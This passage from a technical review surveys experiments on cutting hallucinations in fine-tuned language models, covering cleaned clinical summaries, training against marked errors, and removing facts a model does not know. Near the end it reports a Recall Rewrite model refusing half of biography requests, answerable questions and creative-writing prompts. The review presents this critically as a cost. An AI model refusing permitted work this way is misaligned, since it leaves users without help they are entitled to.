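A program matched each reference sentence with up to five sentences from the notes and counted it as supported if the notes contained all its medical terms and its BERTScore was high enough. Of about a million sentences, 59% failed. In one of them, a patient's chest tube came out "without complications", but the matching notes record only the removal. No person checked all the failed sentences, so some may be supported but worded unusually.

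Adams (2024), in *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, writes that almost every reference has some unsupported content, so filtering is unsuitable for this task. The team therefore trained a model to rewrite the unsupported sentences. They had no corrected sentences to train on, so they used one version of BART to damage supported sentences by replacing some of the medical terms with plausible but wrong ones. A second version learned to restore the original sentence from the damaged one and the matching notes, and to give bad rewrites a low probability.

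The second model then wrote ten candidate replacements for each of the 595,000 unsupported sentences, varying how much it copied from the notes, and a scoring rule picked one. In the paper's main example, the reference describes two cough medicines that don't appear in the notes. The rewritten sentence leaves them out and says that the patient was on BiPAP, a form of breathing support, when she reached the ward. According to the notes, though, the emergency staff had already taken her off it. The revision seems to have removed unsupported information but misrepresented the notes.

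The researchers fine-tuned the same summarizer on the original references and on several altered versions. The table gives the percentage of medical terms in the outputs that are missing from the notes, the percentage of output sentences that an entailment model classified as entailed, and the percentage of supported terms in the references that also appear in the outputs.

| Training method | Unsupported terms | Entailed sentences | Supported terms included |
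|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 36.8 | 48.4 | 48.2 |
| Control codes | 36.5 | 51.5 | 49.0 |
| Loss truncation | 36.3 | 51.7 | 47.4 |
| Unsupported terms left out of the loss | 33.8 | 55.0 | 47.7 |
| Poorly supported references deleted | 18.4 | 61.6 | 46.9 |
| Unsupported sentences replaced with sentences from the notes | 5.4 | 78.6 | 52.4 |
| Unsupported sentences rewritten, close to the notes | 3.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
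| Unsupported sentences rewritten more freely | 5.6 | 76.3 | 57.1 |

Control codes, which had worked well on WikiBio, hardly changed the rate of unsupported terms, probably because even the best-supported group of references contained many unsupported statements. Deleting poor references halved the rate but slightly reduced coverage. Rewriting references cut the rate to between a tenth and a sixth of the original and increased coverage.

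The first column probably overstates the benefit of rewriting, because the same kind of term matching helped decide which sentences to rewrite. The entailment scores, which come from a separate model trained on clinical text, also improved. An experienced clinician rated summaries of ten stays from 1 to 5. Consistency with the notes averaged 1.5 for the model trained on original references, 3.2 after filtering and 3.5 after the freer rewriting. The paper's abstract describes the summaries from the model trained on rewritten references as much more faithful than those from filtered data, but a gap of 0.3 across ten stays is weak support for that. Coherence fell from 3.5 to 2.7. Adams and colleagues suspect this is because their model rewrites each sentence without regard to its place in the summary.

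### Labelling a hundred letters by hand

Large language models can learn a task from few examples, so Hegselmann and colleagues could correct the training data by hand. They drew 100 pairs at random from about 26,000 with fairly short sources and longer patient letters.

Two sixth-year medical students, both co-authors of the paper, marked every stretch of each letter that the source didn't support. They checked facts about the patient only against the source, but accepted general advice such as taking medicines as prescribed. They gave each marked stretch one of eleven labels. Nine were for unsupported facts, such as a condition, a medication, a time or a place, and the other two were for contradicted and incorrect facts. The students practised on twelve letters, labelled the rest separately, and resolved disagreements by discussion.

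The two students found 286 errors in the 100 letters, of which 271 were unsupported and 15 contradicted the source. The largest groups were single unsupported words (76), conditions (52) and times (35). The final list had an average of 2.86 errors per letter, of which both students had independently marked only 1.55. The labelling took each student 30 hours, plus six for the discussion.

The researchers then made three versions of the data. "Original" has the letters as the doctors wrote them. In "Cleaned", they removed or replaced every marked stretch. In "Cleaned & Improved", they also corrected other mistakes and leftover formatting.

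### What the cleaned letters changed

They fine-tuned one copy of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the 100 original letters and another on the 100 cleaned ones. They also tested GPT-4 with five random examples from the original set in its prompt, with five from the cleaned set, and with no examples. All five systems summarized the same 20 new stays. The two students labelled the results in shuffled order, so they didn't know which system had written which letter. The table gives averages per letter.

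| Model and examples | Unsupported or wrong statements | Missing key facts | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 | 3.77 | 97.9 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 3.73 | 96.2 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 0.93 | 151.1 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 0.97 | 158.8 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 0.82 | 165.1 |

Llama 2's letters stayed the same length and left out about as many key facts as before, so its improvement didn't come from writing less. But the average number of medical terms that a patient might not understand rose from 1.05 to 1.68.

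The kinds of error that became less common also fit the explanation. Removing unsupported content from the training data reduced Llama 2's total errors over the 20 letters from 52 to 31. Unsupported conditions fell from 16 to 7 and unsupported medications from 9 to 1, which accounts for 17 of the 21 fewer errors. Statements that contradicted the source did not decrease, going from three to four.

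In an example with an invented patient, the model trained on original letters told her to increase her dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that nothing in the source supports. The model trained on cleaned letters told her to keep taking her medicines as before. Both models wrongly told her to continue antibiotics at home.

GPT-4 made about as many errors with cleaned examples as with none, so the original examples may have made it worse. Instruct Davinci's summaries of BBC articles also became less faithful when the prompt included XSum references. But GPT-4's error counts with the original and cleaned examples differed by six across 20 letters, which Hegselmann and colleagues call marginal.

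### Why this is closer to a causal test, and how small it is

The model, the sources and the number of examples were the same in both conditions, and the training letters differed only where the students had marked an error, whereas audits can't rule out other differences between datasets. Earlier corrections made other changes too. FaithDial's editors gave the speaker a new persona, E2E's corrected lists were more varied, and RotoWire's trimmed reports were much shorter. The letters come closer to isolating the effect of unsupported content, as did the experiment in which Obaid ul Islam and colleagues inserted unsupported sentences into clean chart summaries. The letters also have an advantage over that experiment, because real doctors wrote the additions.

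The test is small, though. If we treat the two sets of 20 letters as independent samples, the paper's standard deviations imply that chance alone would produce a gap as large as Llama 2's about one time in seven, and one as large as GPT-4's about one time in four. Both conditions used the same 20 stays, so comparing them stay by stay might be more sensitive. The experiment also seems to have used a single fine-tuned model per condition, and another training run might have given a different gap.

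Llama 2 trained on the original letters made 2.60 errors per letter, close to the 2.86 in the letters themselves, as expected from the loss argument. When trained on the cleaned letters, it still made 1.55. The students may have missed some unsupported content in the training letters, and 100 examples may not undo tendencies from pretraining. The source was also only one section of the record, so some of the statements the students marked as unsupported probably have support elsewhere in the record.

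The experiment can't show whether cleaning affected the quality of the letters, because the students rated quality only for models that used the "Cleaned & Improved" version. They gave Llama 2's letters a median of 4 out of 5 for consistency with the source. The doctors' own letters received 3, as did letters from an older model fine-tuned on 20,942 uncorrected examples. The older model's ratings on the other qualities were also similar to the doctors'. It had the best ROUGE scores on the full dataset, but GPT-4, which scored lower, received better ratings on all five qualities.

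Hegselmann and colleagues also tried to automate the labelling, which would make it possible to clean many more letters. At best, GPT-4 found about 21% of the errors that the students had marked in the doctors' letters, and only 20% of the passages it flagged matched those errors. A program that looked for medical terms missing from the source did worse.

### Training a model against marked words

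In *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) keep marked errors in the training data, rather than removing them as cleaning does, and train the model to avoid them. They don't use human references, which they consider poor. Four models with about 1 to 8 billion parameters summarized articles from CNN/DM and XSum and conversations from SAMSum, and GPT-4o marked the unfaithful words. About 43% of the 111,897 summaries contained marked words.

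The researchers compared three ways of using these marks. Each gives unfaithful summaries a weight of $\epsilon$ and faithful summaries a weight of $1 - \epsilon$.

Gradient ascent reverses the sign of the ordinary loss for the marked words $H$, so that training lowers their probability:

$$\epsilon \sum_{x \in H} \log p(x).$$

Unlikelihood training instead penalizes the model for the probability it gives to a marked word:

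$$-\epsilon \sum_{x \in H} \log\big(1 - p(x)\big).$$

The difference matters once a word has become unlikely. As its probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the logarithm in the first formula falls from −4.6 to −9.2, and it can keep falling without limit. The model can therefore always lower the loss by making the word even less likely, even if this damages the rest of its language. In the second formula, the penalty at 0.01 is already only about 0.01, so making the word less likely barely lowers the loss.

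Task vector negation works on the model's weights. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model on faithful summaries and another on unfaithful ones. Subtracting the original weights $\theta_{pre}$ from each copy gives two sets of changes, $\tau_{pos}$ and $\tau_{neg}$. The final model adds the first set and subtracts the second:

$$\theta = \theta_{pre} + (1 - \epsilon)\,\tau_{pos} - \epsilon\,\tau_{neg}.$$

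As the paper describes it, the second copy learns from whole unfaithful summaries, so this method may make little use of the individual marks.

The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on only the faithful summaries, which amounts to filtering. The table shows SAMSum consistency scores from G-Eval, which uses GPT-4o to compare a summary with its source.

| Model | Faithful summaries only | Gradient ascent | Unlikelihood | Task vectors |
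|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 4.04 | 4.09 | 4.17 | 4.01 |
| SmolLM2, 1.7B | 4.17 | 4.18 | 4.34 | 4.23 |
| OLMo 2, 7B | 4.53 | 4.55 | 4.68 | 4.73 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 4.58 | 4.64 | 4.75 | 4.76 |

Although the researchers write that every method improved every model, task vector negation slightly lowered the smallest model's score. Unlikelihood training worked best on the two small models, and task vector negation worked best on the two larger ones. Gradient ascent helped a little at $\epsilon = 0.01$, but higher values could leave a model unable to write coherent text. Unlikelihood training still helped at $\epsilon = 0.7$.

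In one conversation, Robert offers to collect balloons for a birthday and asks Pam to text him the shop's address. The baseline model wrote that Robert would provide the address. After gradient ascent or unlikelihood training, the model correctly wrote that he asked for it. After task vector negation, the model wrote that Pam had given him the address, which the conversation doesn't show.

GPT-4o both marked the training data and produced these scores, so a model could raise its score by learning what GPT-4o counts as an error. AlignScore, a separate automatic measure, also rose, while BARTScore mostly fell. The researchers suspect that BARTScore, which depends on how probable a text is, doesn't suit models trained to lower the probability of certain words. They had no human ratings and leave open whether GPT-4o's marks are reliable. GPT-4's poor results on the patient letters are a reason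 for caution, although finding errors in a short conversation may be much easier.

### Model size and divergent tables

Mahapatra and Garain (2024) conclude in *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation* that small models cope better with divergence than larger ones. The opposite might seem likely, because larger models know more and follow their input more closely. The study fine-tuned twelve models, from a BART with 0.1 billion parameters to a Llama 2 with 13 billion, on E2E and four other datasets of tables, graphs or attribute lists. Within a family, larger models generally wrote more fluently and matched the references better, but they often scored slightly lower on faithfulness. On E2E, for example, the score fell from 0.094 for the smaller Llama 2 to 0.089 for the larger one.

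Later that year they reached the opposite conclusion in *An Extensive Evaluation of Factual Consistency in Large Language Models* (2024). They fine-tuned the same models on the same datasets and found that larger ones were generally more consistent. Three graduate students also checked 20 outputs for each of six models on three datasets. The share with a wrong or irrelevant fact on E2E fell from 23% for the smaller T5 to 15% for the larger one. For Llama 2 it was 12% at both sizes, and on DART, a graph dataset, it rose from 15% to 17%. With 20 outputs, differences of a few points mean little. A majority vote on 20 outputs can only give multiples of 5%, so the published percentages must come from some other count.

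The first paper measured faithfulness only with BARTScore, and the second used four other automatic measures. The researchers also switched from beam search to random sampling and changed how they fine-tuned the smaller models. Any of these changes could explain the reversal. BARTScore is a plausible cause, given Huang and colleagues' results with it.

Both papers also sort the test examples by how far the reference diverges from the source. The first defines divergence from the sets of words in the source, $s$, and the reference, $r$:

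$$\text{div}(s, r) = 1 - \frac{|s \cap r|}{|s \cup r|}.$$

All the models scored worse on the most divergent examples. This doesn't show that divergent references caused the errors, because the researchers varied divergence in the test data, not the training data. The formula also counts a faithful paraphrase as divergent. Some of the measures, like ROUGE, compare an output with the reference, so an output can score lower for being faithful. To find out whether larger models learn less of the habit of adding unsupported content, researchers would have to train several sizes on both divergent and corrected references, as Hegselmann and colleagues did with one size of Llama 2.

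## Instruction data: answers that go beyond the prompt or the model's knowledge

The medical students could check a patient letter against the hospital record, but many instruction pairs consist only of a prompt and an answer. In Open Assistant, a collection of crowd-written conversations, one prompt is "what is dark matter". The human answer includes the fact that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The prompt doesn't supply this fact, so a model can produce it only from what it learned in pretraining. Qwen3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, evidently hadn't learned it. When asked for the figure in five different wordings, twice each, it always answered 27%, which is dark matter's share of the universe's total mass and energy.

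A model trained on a human-written answer that includes a figure it doesn't know learns to state figures without any basis, much as a summarizer learns to add a year that its article omits. The model's own knowledge takes the place of the source, so the same training pair can be faulty for one model but not for another. Papers call a fact unknown or unfamiliar when the pretrained model can't produce it, even if the fact is true.

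Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, measured how common such facts are. They split 3,467 Open Assistant answers into 64,301 claims, of which 39,853 required knowledge from outside the prompt. By their test, 20.6% of those claims were unknown to Qwen3 4B and 19.3% to OLMo 3 7B, a model from a different developer.

### Prompts that include a passage

Some instruction pairs have a source, because the prompt asks for a summary of a passage or an answer based on it. Anything the answer adds is then unsupported by the source, even if the model knows it to be true. The 20.6% figure doesn't measure these additions, because it counts only what the model fails to recall. Becker and colleagues cite a more direct test by Thulke and others (2025), who found that removing training examples that were unfaithful to the retrieved text made a model more faithful when it answered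 from retrieved documents.

A remedy for facts the model can't recall may leave unsupported content in these pairs. Of the methods discussed below, FLAME keeps the human answer, including any unsupported details, when a prompt asks for a summary. Recall Rewrite checks added details against the model's memory. If the reference for the Marlow Bay article gives the pool's opening date as the 1930s and the model can recall when it opened, the detail stays even though the article doesn't support it.

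### Sorting facts by how well a model knows them

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied short-answer questions with no source text. They took the questions from a public database of facts and used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model.

To test how well the model could answer each question before fine-tuning, the researchers put the question in ten prompts, each with four randomly chosen example questions and answers. For each prompt, they collected the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, or 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort the questions into four categories.

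| Category | Correct answers before fine-tuning | Example | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The most likely answer is right in all ten prompts | Who founded Science of Mind? Ernest Holmes | 24% |
| Maybe known | The most likely answer is right in some prompts | What is the capital of Toledo District? Punta Gorda | 23% |
| Weakly known | Only some random samples are right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? Journalist | 17% |
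| Unknown | No answer is right | Where is Benedict located? Hubbard County | 36% |

The researchers built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. They stopped training either when accuracy on separate development questions peaked (after 5 to 10 passes through the data) or after 50 passes, when the model reproduced every training answer. The test questions covered different facts from the training questions, so the model had to answer them from what it already knew.

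### New facts are slow to learn and damage old ones

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When accuracy peaked, it had learned most of the known training facts but few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training data made almost no difference to accuracy at that point, but after 50 passes it made a large difference, which grew with the share of unknown facts.

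A simple equation described the accuracy on test questions, in percent, across all the training sets:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{kn}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{unk}}{|D|}.$$

$N_{kn}$ and $N_{unk}$ are the numbers of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. When half the training facts are unknown, the equation predicts 40.6% accuracy for a model that has learned all the known facts and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% for a model that has learned everything. Measured accuracy for this mixture fell by the same 4.2 points, from 43.0% to 38.8%, though both figures are about two points above the predictions.

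Gekhman and colleagues also trained on facts from one category at a time. The table shows the percentage of test questions that each model answered correctly. The first figure in each cell is for training that stopped early, and the second is for 50 passes.

| Training facts | All test questions | Highly known | Maybe known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 |
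| Maybe known | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 |
| Weakly known | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 |
| Natural mixture | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning on unknown facts alone, the model got 44% of the highly known questions wrong, although its most likely answer to each had always been right beforehand.

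The loss argument explains why a model would guess where it lacks information, but not why this model lost answers that it had. The researchers think it learned a general habit of answering without a basis in its knowledge. Their evidence is that the same pattern appeared on seven types of question that were not in the training data, so training on where places are could lead to errors about who founded companies.

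Another explanation is interference, and Becker and colleagues cite a 2026 paper that attributes such errors to new facts disrupting stored ones. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. The accuracy scores can't show whether the errors come from a habit of guessing or from interference, because the model in these experiments answered every question, whichever facts it had trained on.

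The researchers then replaced the answers to the unknown questions in the half-unknown training set with "I don't know". With early stopping, the model answered only 58.7% of the test questions, and 61.8% of those answers were right. As a share of all questions, correct answers fell from 43% to about 36%, while wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22%. After 50 passes, accuracy on the answered questions was still 61.8%, so longer training no longer reduced it.

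### The answers attached to unfamiliar examples

In a multiple-choice experiment, Kang and colleagues found that a model's guesses drifted towards the answer letters in its unfamiliar training examples. They also tested short written answers by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on three versions of TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They measured how unfamiliar each question was by counting how many of 12 answers sampled from the pretrained model were wrong.

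- With correct answers throughout the training data, the model's answers became increasingly wrong as the test questions became less familiar.
- With "I don't know" attached to the unfamiliar training questions, the model increasingly gave that answer to unfamiliar test questions, and still answered most familiar ones correctly.
- With the same number of "I don't know" answers spread regardless of familiarity, the model declined to answer about equally often at every level.

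The third version shows that the number of refusals in the data isn't enough to teach a model when to refuse. This is stronger evidence for a learned habit than PaLM 2-S's accuracy scores, because all three versions used the same training questions and differed only in the answers.

The loss argument doesn't cover reinforcement learning, but Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern there. They gave a model 2 points for a correct multiple-choice answer and took away 3 for a wrong one. A random guess among four options is worth $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points on average. When declining to answer also lost 3 points, guessing was better, and the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When declining lost no points, it was better than guessing, and the model increasingly declined.

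Longer answers are harder to score, so developers often train a reward model to score them. A reward model can also be wrong about unfamiliar subjects, and its errors do the most harm when they give false claims high scores. Kang and colleagues trained one reward model on biographies and plot summaries by GPT-3.5, and another on texts by Llama 2 7B, the model they were fine-tuning. Llama 2's texts about unfamiliar subjects were mostly wrong, so the second reward model learned to give low scores to claims about them.

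With ordinary fine-tuning, 47% of the facts in the biographies were true. Reinforcement learning raised this to 53% with the first reward model and 64% with the second. For plot summaries, the figures were 45%, 54% and 80%. The model trained with the second reward model stated at least as many true facts as the ordinarily fine-tuned model and far fewer false ones, so the improvement didn't come from withholding correct information. But it wrote vaguer answers about obscure subjects. Asked about the puppet show *Sam and Friends*, the ordinarily fine-tuned model invented a yellow dog and his owner Jimmy. The other model described "a series of short films featuring puppets", which is close, though it was a television show.

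### Human answers compared with the model's own

If unknown facts are the problem, a model should do better when it trains on its own answers, even if they are worse than human-written ones. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, tested this first with biographies. They had Llama 2 7B write biographies of 500 people, once from memory and once with retrieved documents, and fine-tuned a copy of the model on each set. They scored each copy's biographies of 183 other people with FActScore, which splits a text into single facts and calculates the percentage that Wikipedia supports.

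| Model | FActScore | True facts per biography | False facts per biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, from memory | 39.1 | 14.4 | 22.0 |
| Pretrained, with retrieved documents | 55.4 | 18.6 | 15.9 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from memory | 37.9 | 13.4 | 21.8 |
| Fine-tuned on biographies from documents | 35.7 | 13.5 | 23.7 |

The biographies written from documents were much more accurate than those written from memory, but the model trained on them was slightly less accurate than the one trained on the biographies from memory. It stated about as many true facts and two more false ones. The biographies from documents contained slightly fewer facts in total, so the model wasn't simply imitating longer biographies.

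That gap is only 2.2 points, but it was much larger with preference training. When the preferred answers came from the version with documents and the rejected ones from memory, FActScore fell to 23.5, with 34.9 false facts per biography. When both came from memory and the preferred answers were chosen by FActScore, the score rose to 41.6.

Lin and colleagues then studied general instructions, using Llama 2 70B and 3,200 Open Assistant prompts. FLAME first has a model decide whether a prompt requires facts. If it does, FLAME replaces the human answer with answers that the pretrained model wrote after seeing five similar examples. Otherwise, it keeps the human answer. The second column of the table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each model's answers to those of the model trained only on human answers, across 805 general prompts. The other columns are for biographies.

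| Training answers | Preferred to human-trained | FActScore | True facts | False facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (five examples in the prompt) | not tested | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
| Human | n/a | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| The model's own | 48.1% | 48.5 | 19.6 | 20.6 |
| FLAME's mixture | 51.2% | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |

Training on the mixture instead of human answers alone removed about seven false facts and about one true fact per biography, and the model followed instructions just as well. The benefit was less consistent on other questions. On FAVA, a set of 141 prompts that require knowledge, FActScore was 54.4 with human answers and 54.2 with the mixture.

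Training only on the model's own answers still raised false facts from 13.5 to 20.6, so unfamiliar content in human answers can't be the only cause. The fine-tuned models wrote longer biographies, with more true and more false facts. Preference training for helpfulness added further detail and raised the human-trained model's false facts to 35.0. Lin and colleagues also trained a model that started from the FLAME mixture and added preference pairs favouring the more accurate answer. Its biographies contained 28.5 false facts and 25.9 true ones, compared with 24.6 true facts for the ordinary version.

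### Keeping only familiar examples

Removing facts the model doesn't know from instruction data is equivalent to filtering out summaries with unsupported content. Gekhman and colleagues found that it prevented the damage from long training without lowering the best accuracy. They also report that the developers of Llama 3 aligned their instruction examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

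*Aligning Large Language Models to Follow Instructions and Hallucinate Less* (2025) introduces NOVA, which selects the examples that best fit a model's existing knowledge. In tests on Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, NOVA kept only 5% to 15% of the instruction data. The paper reports consistently better results on three benchmarks than methods that select examples for quality. Selecting for quality can keep the wrong examples, because an expert's detailed answer may be the best in a dataset and also the most likely to contain facts that the model has never learned.

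NOVA's models also reportedly followed instructions well, in some cases better than models trained on data selected for that purpose. This resembles the result for dialogue, where T5 lost little when trained on only 16% of the replies.

Limiting training data to the facts a model knows best can also lower its accuracy. PaLM 2-S did best after training on facts it produced correctly only sometimes, answering 43.6% of test questions correctly, compared with 40.5% after training on facts it knew well. Training on the less familiar facts seems to teach the model to retrieve what it has stored.

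### Rewriting answers to fit what the model knows

Becker and colleagues compared ways of changing individual claims instead of discarding whole answers. They fine-tuned Qwen3 4B on 3,468 Open Assistant examples in five ways, including FLAME, two methods of their own, and an earlier method called UNIT, which removes claims that get a low probability from the pretrained model.

In Evidence Rewrite, the pretrained model answers the prompt, then expands its answer. A program splits the result into claims, looks for evidence in Wikipedia and deletes those the evidence doesn't support. GPT-4o mini then writes a new answer from the remaining claims.

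Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer. GPT-5 mini writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge, and the pretrained model answers each question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two questions get a confirming answer and at most two get a contradicting one. GPT-5 mini then removes the unknown claims and keeps the rest of the answer. If too little is left, it replaces the answer with a refusal, which happened in 302 examples.

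The table gives results for 500 prompts in each of two tests. The WildHalu prompts are about people, places and things, roughly half of which have no Wikipedia page. The prompts in the other test are for biographies of people who do have one.

| Training answers | WildHalu: supported | True claims | Refusals | Biographies: supported | True claims | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 76.6% | 8,059 | 2 | 36.0% | 5,061 | 4 |
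| FLAME | 73.0% | 7,882 | 6 | 34.0% | 5,066 | 6 |
| UNIT | 81.2% | 8,111 | 0 | 45.1% | 5,043 | 3 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 80.1% | 7,842 | 1 | 42.3% | 3,663 | 6 |
| Recall Rewrite | 84.2% | 6,157 | 55 | 56.2% | 2,561 | 252 |

Recall Rewrite had the highest share of supported claims, but it refused to write half of the biographies and stated half as many true claims. False claims in biographies fell from roughly 9,000 to 2,000, as calculated from the percentages. It mostly refused to write about people the human-trained model had made things up about. UNIT's gain was smaller, but it kept almost all the true claims, so it may be the better choice for an assistant that people expect to answer.

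The paper also reports that the average biography score rose from 34.1 to 76.4 with Recall Rewrite. A refusal counts as fully supported, so the 252 refusals alone contribute about 50 of the 76.4 points. The answers the model did write averaged about 52.

FLAME's failure here conflicts with the results of Lin and colleagues, who also used Open Assistant. Model size may explain the difference. Llama 2 70B probably gives more accurate answers from memory than Qwen3 4B, and training a small model on its own mistakes can reinforce them. Evidence Rewrite also starts from the model's own answers but removes the unsupported claims, and it did better than FLAME on both tests.

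Becker and colleagues tested the cause directly by varying the share of knowledge-requiring claims that the model knew, while keeping the prompts and the numbers of answers and refusals fixed.

| Known claims in training | WildHalu: supported | Biographies: supported | True claims in biographies | Refused biographies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 84.7% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 78.7% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
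| 0% | 79.0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

All of the improvement came between 50% and 100%, which doesn't fit the linear relation that Gekhman and colleagues found. All three training sets contained 302 refusals, but only the model trained without unknown claims refused often. Kang and colleagues' results suggest this may be because a model learns a mixture of refusing and stating unknown facts when its training answers about unfamiliar subjects include both. The comparison is imperfect because the answers contained fewer claims on average as the share of known claims fell.

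A similar experiment with OLMo 3 7B gave a smaller gain. Recall Rewrite raised the share of biography claims that were supported from 37.3% to 47.3%, while the number of true claims fell from 5,347 to 3,730.

The method also removes claims within the model's knowledge. One human answer states that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Nine of the model's ten answers gave the right year, but answers to three questions named the wrong city, so the program deleted the claim. Some refusals were unrelated to missing knowledge. One replaced the answer to a logic puzzle about whether someone who has eaten no food has eaten a pizza, although the program had marked none of the answer's claims as unknown.

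The fine-tuned model also refused too readily. On a test that included questions about invented things, it refused 79.1% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 50.7% for the human-trained model, but 37% of its refusals were to answerable questions. It also refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, mostly requests for creative writing. Its average over four tests of general ability, including that one, fell only from 69.8 to 68.9.

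### Soft targets from a larger model

A training answer gives the model one correct next word at each step. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) argue that this makes models overconfident, because several words could often follow. They add a second term to the loss, based on the probabilities of a larger "teacher" model:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log s_y - \alpha \sum_k t_k \log s_k.$$

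Here $s_k$ is the probability that the smaller model gives to word $k$, $t_k$ is the teacher's probability, $y$ is the word in the training answer, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the teacher's term.

For one example in the missing-year dataset, the ordinary loss is lowest when the model gives "2014" a probability of 1. The teacher's term pulls the model towards dividing its probability among the three years and the option of adding no year. Across 100 references, though, the ordinary loss already leads to that distribution. Soft targets therefore help only if the teacher's probabilities are better than the frequencies in the data. A teacher that has learned to add a year 60% of the time will train the smaller model to do the same, and a teacher with more knowledge than the smaller model may train it to state facts it can't recall.

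Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned three teachers on Dolly, a general instruction dataset, then used each to train a smaller model on the same data. They tested the smaller models on news summaries, so this experiment measures faithfulness to a source. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with training that puts the heaviest weight on the teacher's term. The first two columns of figures show the percentage of summaries that Vectara's classifier judged consistent with the article. The last column shows the factual rate, which a separate classifier derives from how much attention the model pays to the article.

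| Smaller model | CNN/DM, consistent | XSum, consistent | XSum, factual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 86.3 → 87.7 | 73.8 → 76.2 | 91.2 → 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.5 → 93.8 | 79.2 → 80.9 | 59.1 → 59.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92.3 → 92.5 | 76.0 → 77.6 | 71.6 → 73.6 |

The researchers say these results confirm that soft targets significantly reduce hallucination, but the gains are small. On XSum, consistency rose by 1.6 to 2.4 points, while ordinary fine-tuning's results had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.7 points across learning rates and batch sizes. The factual rate fell for Llama 2 on both datasets, and for Llama 3.1 on CNN/DM. ROUGE-L changed by less than two points, but it can't show whether the summaries became less informative.

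### How far the parallel with summarization holds

PaLM 2-S learned known facts before unknown ones, just as BART learned the supported words in XSum's references before the unsupported ones. Stopping training early therefore avoids some of the damage, although Gekhman and colleagues warn that this may work less well when a training set mixes many tasks whose performance peaks at different times.

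Training examples that models couldn't account for also made them worse at the rest of the task. In instruction tuning, such examples damaged knowledge that the model already had. In basketball reports written from tables, models became more accurate about the numbers in the table after Hongmin Wang removed the unsupported numbers from the training reports.

Unsupported content is much harder to detect without a source. Anyone can compare a summary with its article, and the result holds for every model trained on the pair. To check whether an answer in instruction data goes beyond a model's knowledge, a developer has to question that model, then repeat the work for the next one. Recall Rewrite cost about $44 in fees for 3,468 short examples, and Becker and colleagues say that large datasets will need cheaper methods.

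Removing an unsupported detail from a summary usually does little harm, because the reader still has the article. A person who asks for a biography wants facts, and most of the facts that Recall Rewrite deletes may be true. Refusing half of the biographies is a much greater loss than leaving a year out of a summary. Where the fact matters, supplying a document may be better than training the model to say less, since the model can then base its answer on a source.

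Missing knowledge explains fewer errors than the fine-tuning experiments might suggest. Hu and colleagues also gave current models 500 everyday choices in which the tempting option breaks a practical constraint. For example, someone who wants to wash a car at a car wash 50 metres away has to drive there, but many models recommend walking. Error rates ranged from 3.6% for a Gemini model to 36.4% for a DeepSeek model. Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to common associations from pretraining, such as between short distances and walking. Removing unknown facts from instruction data would not correct these errors.
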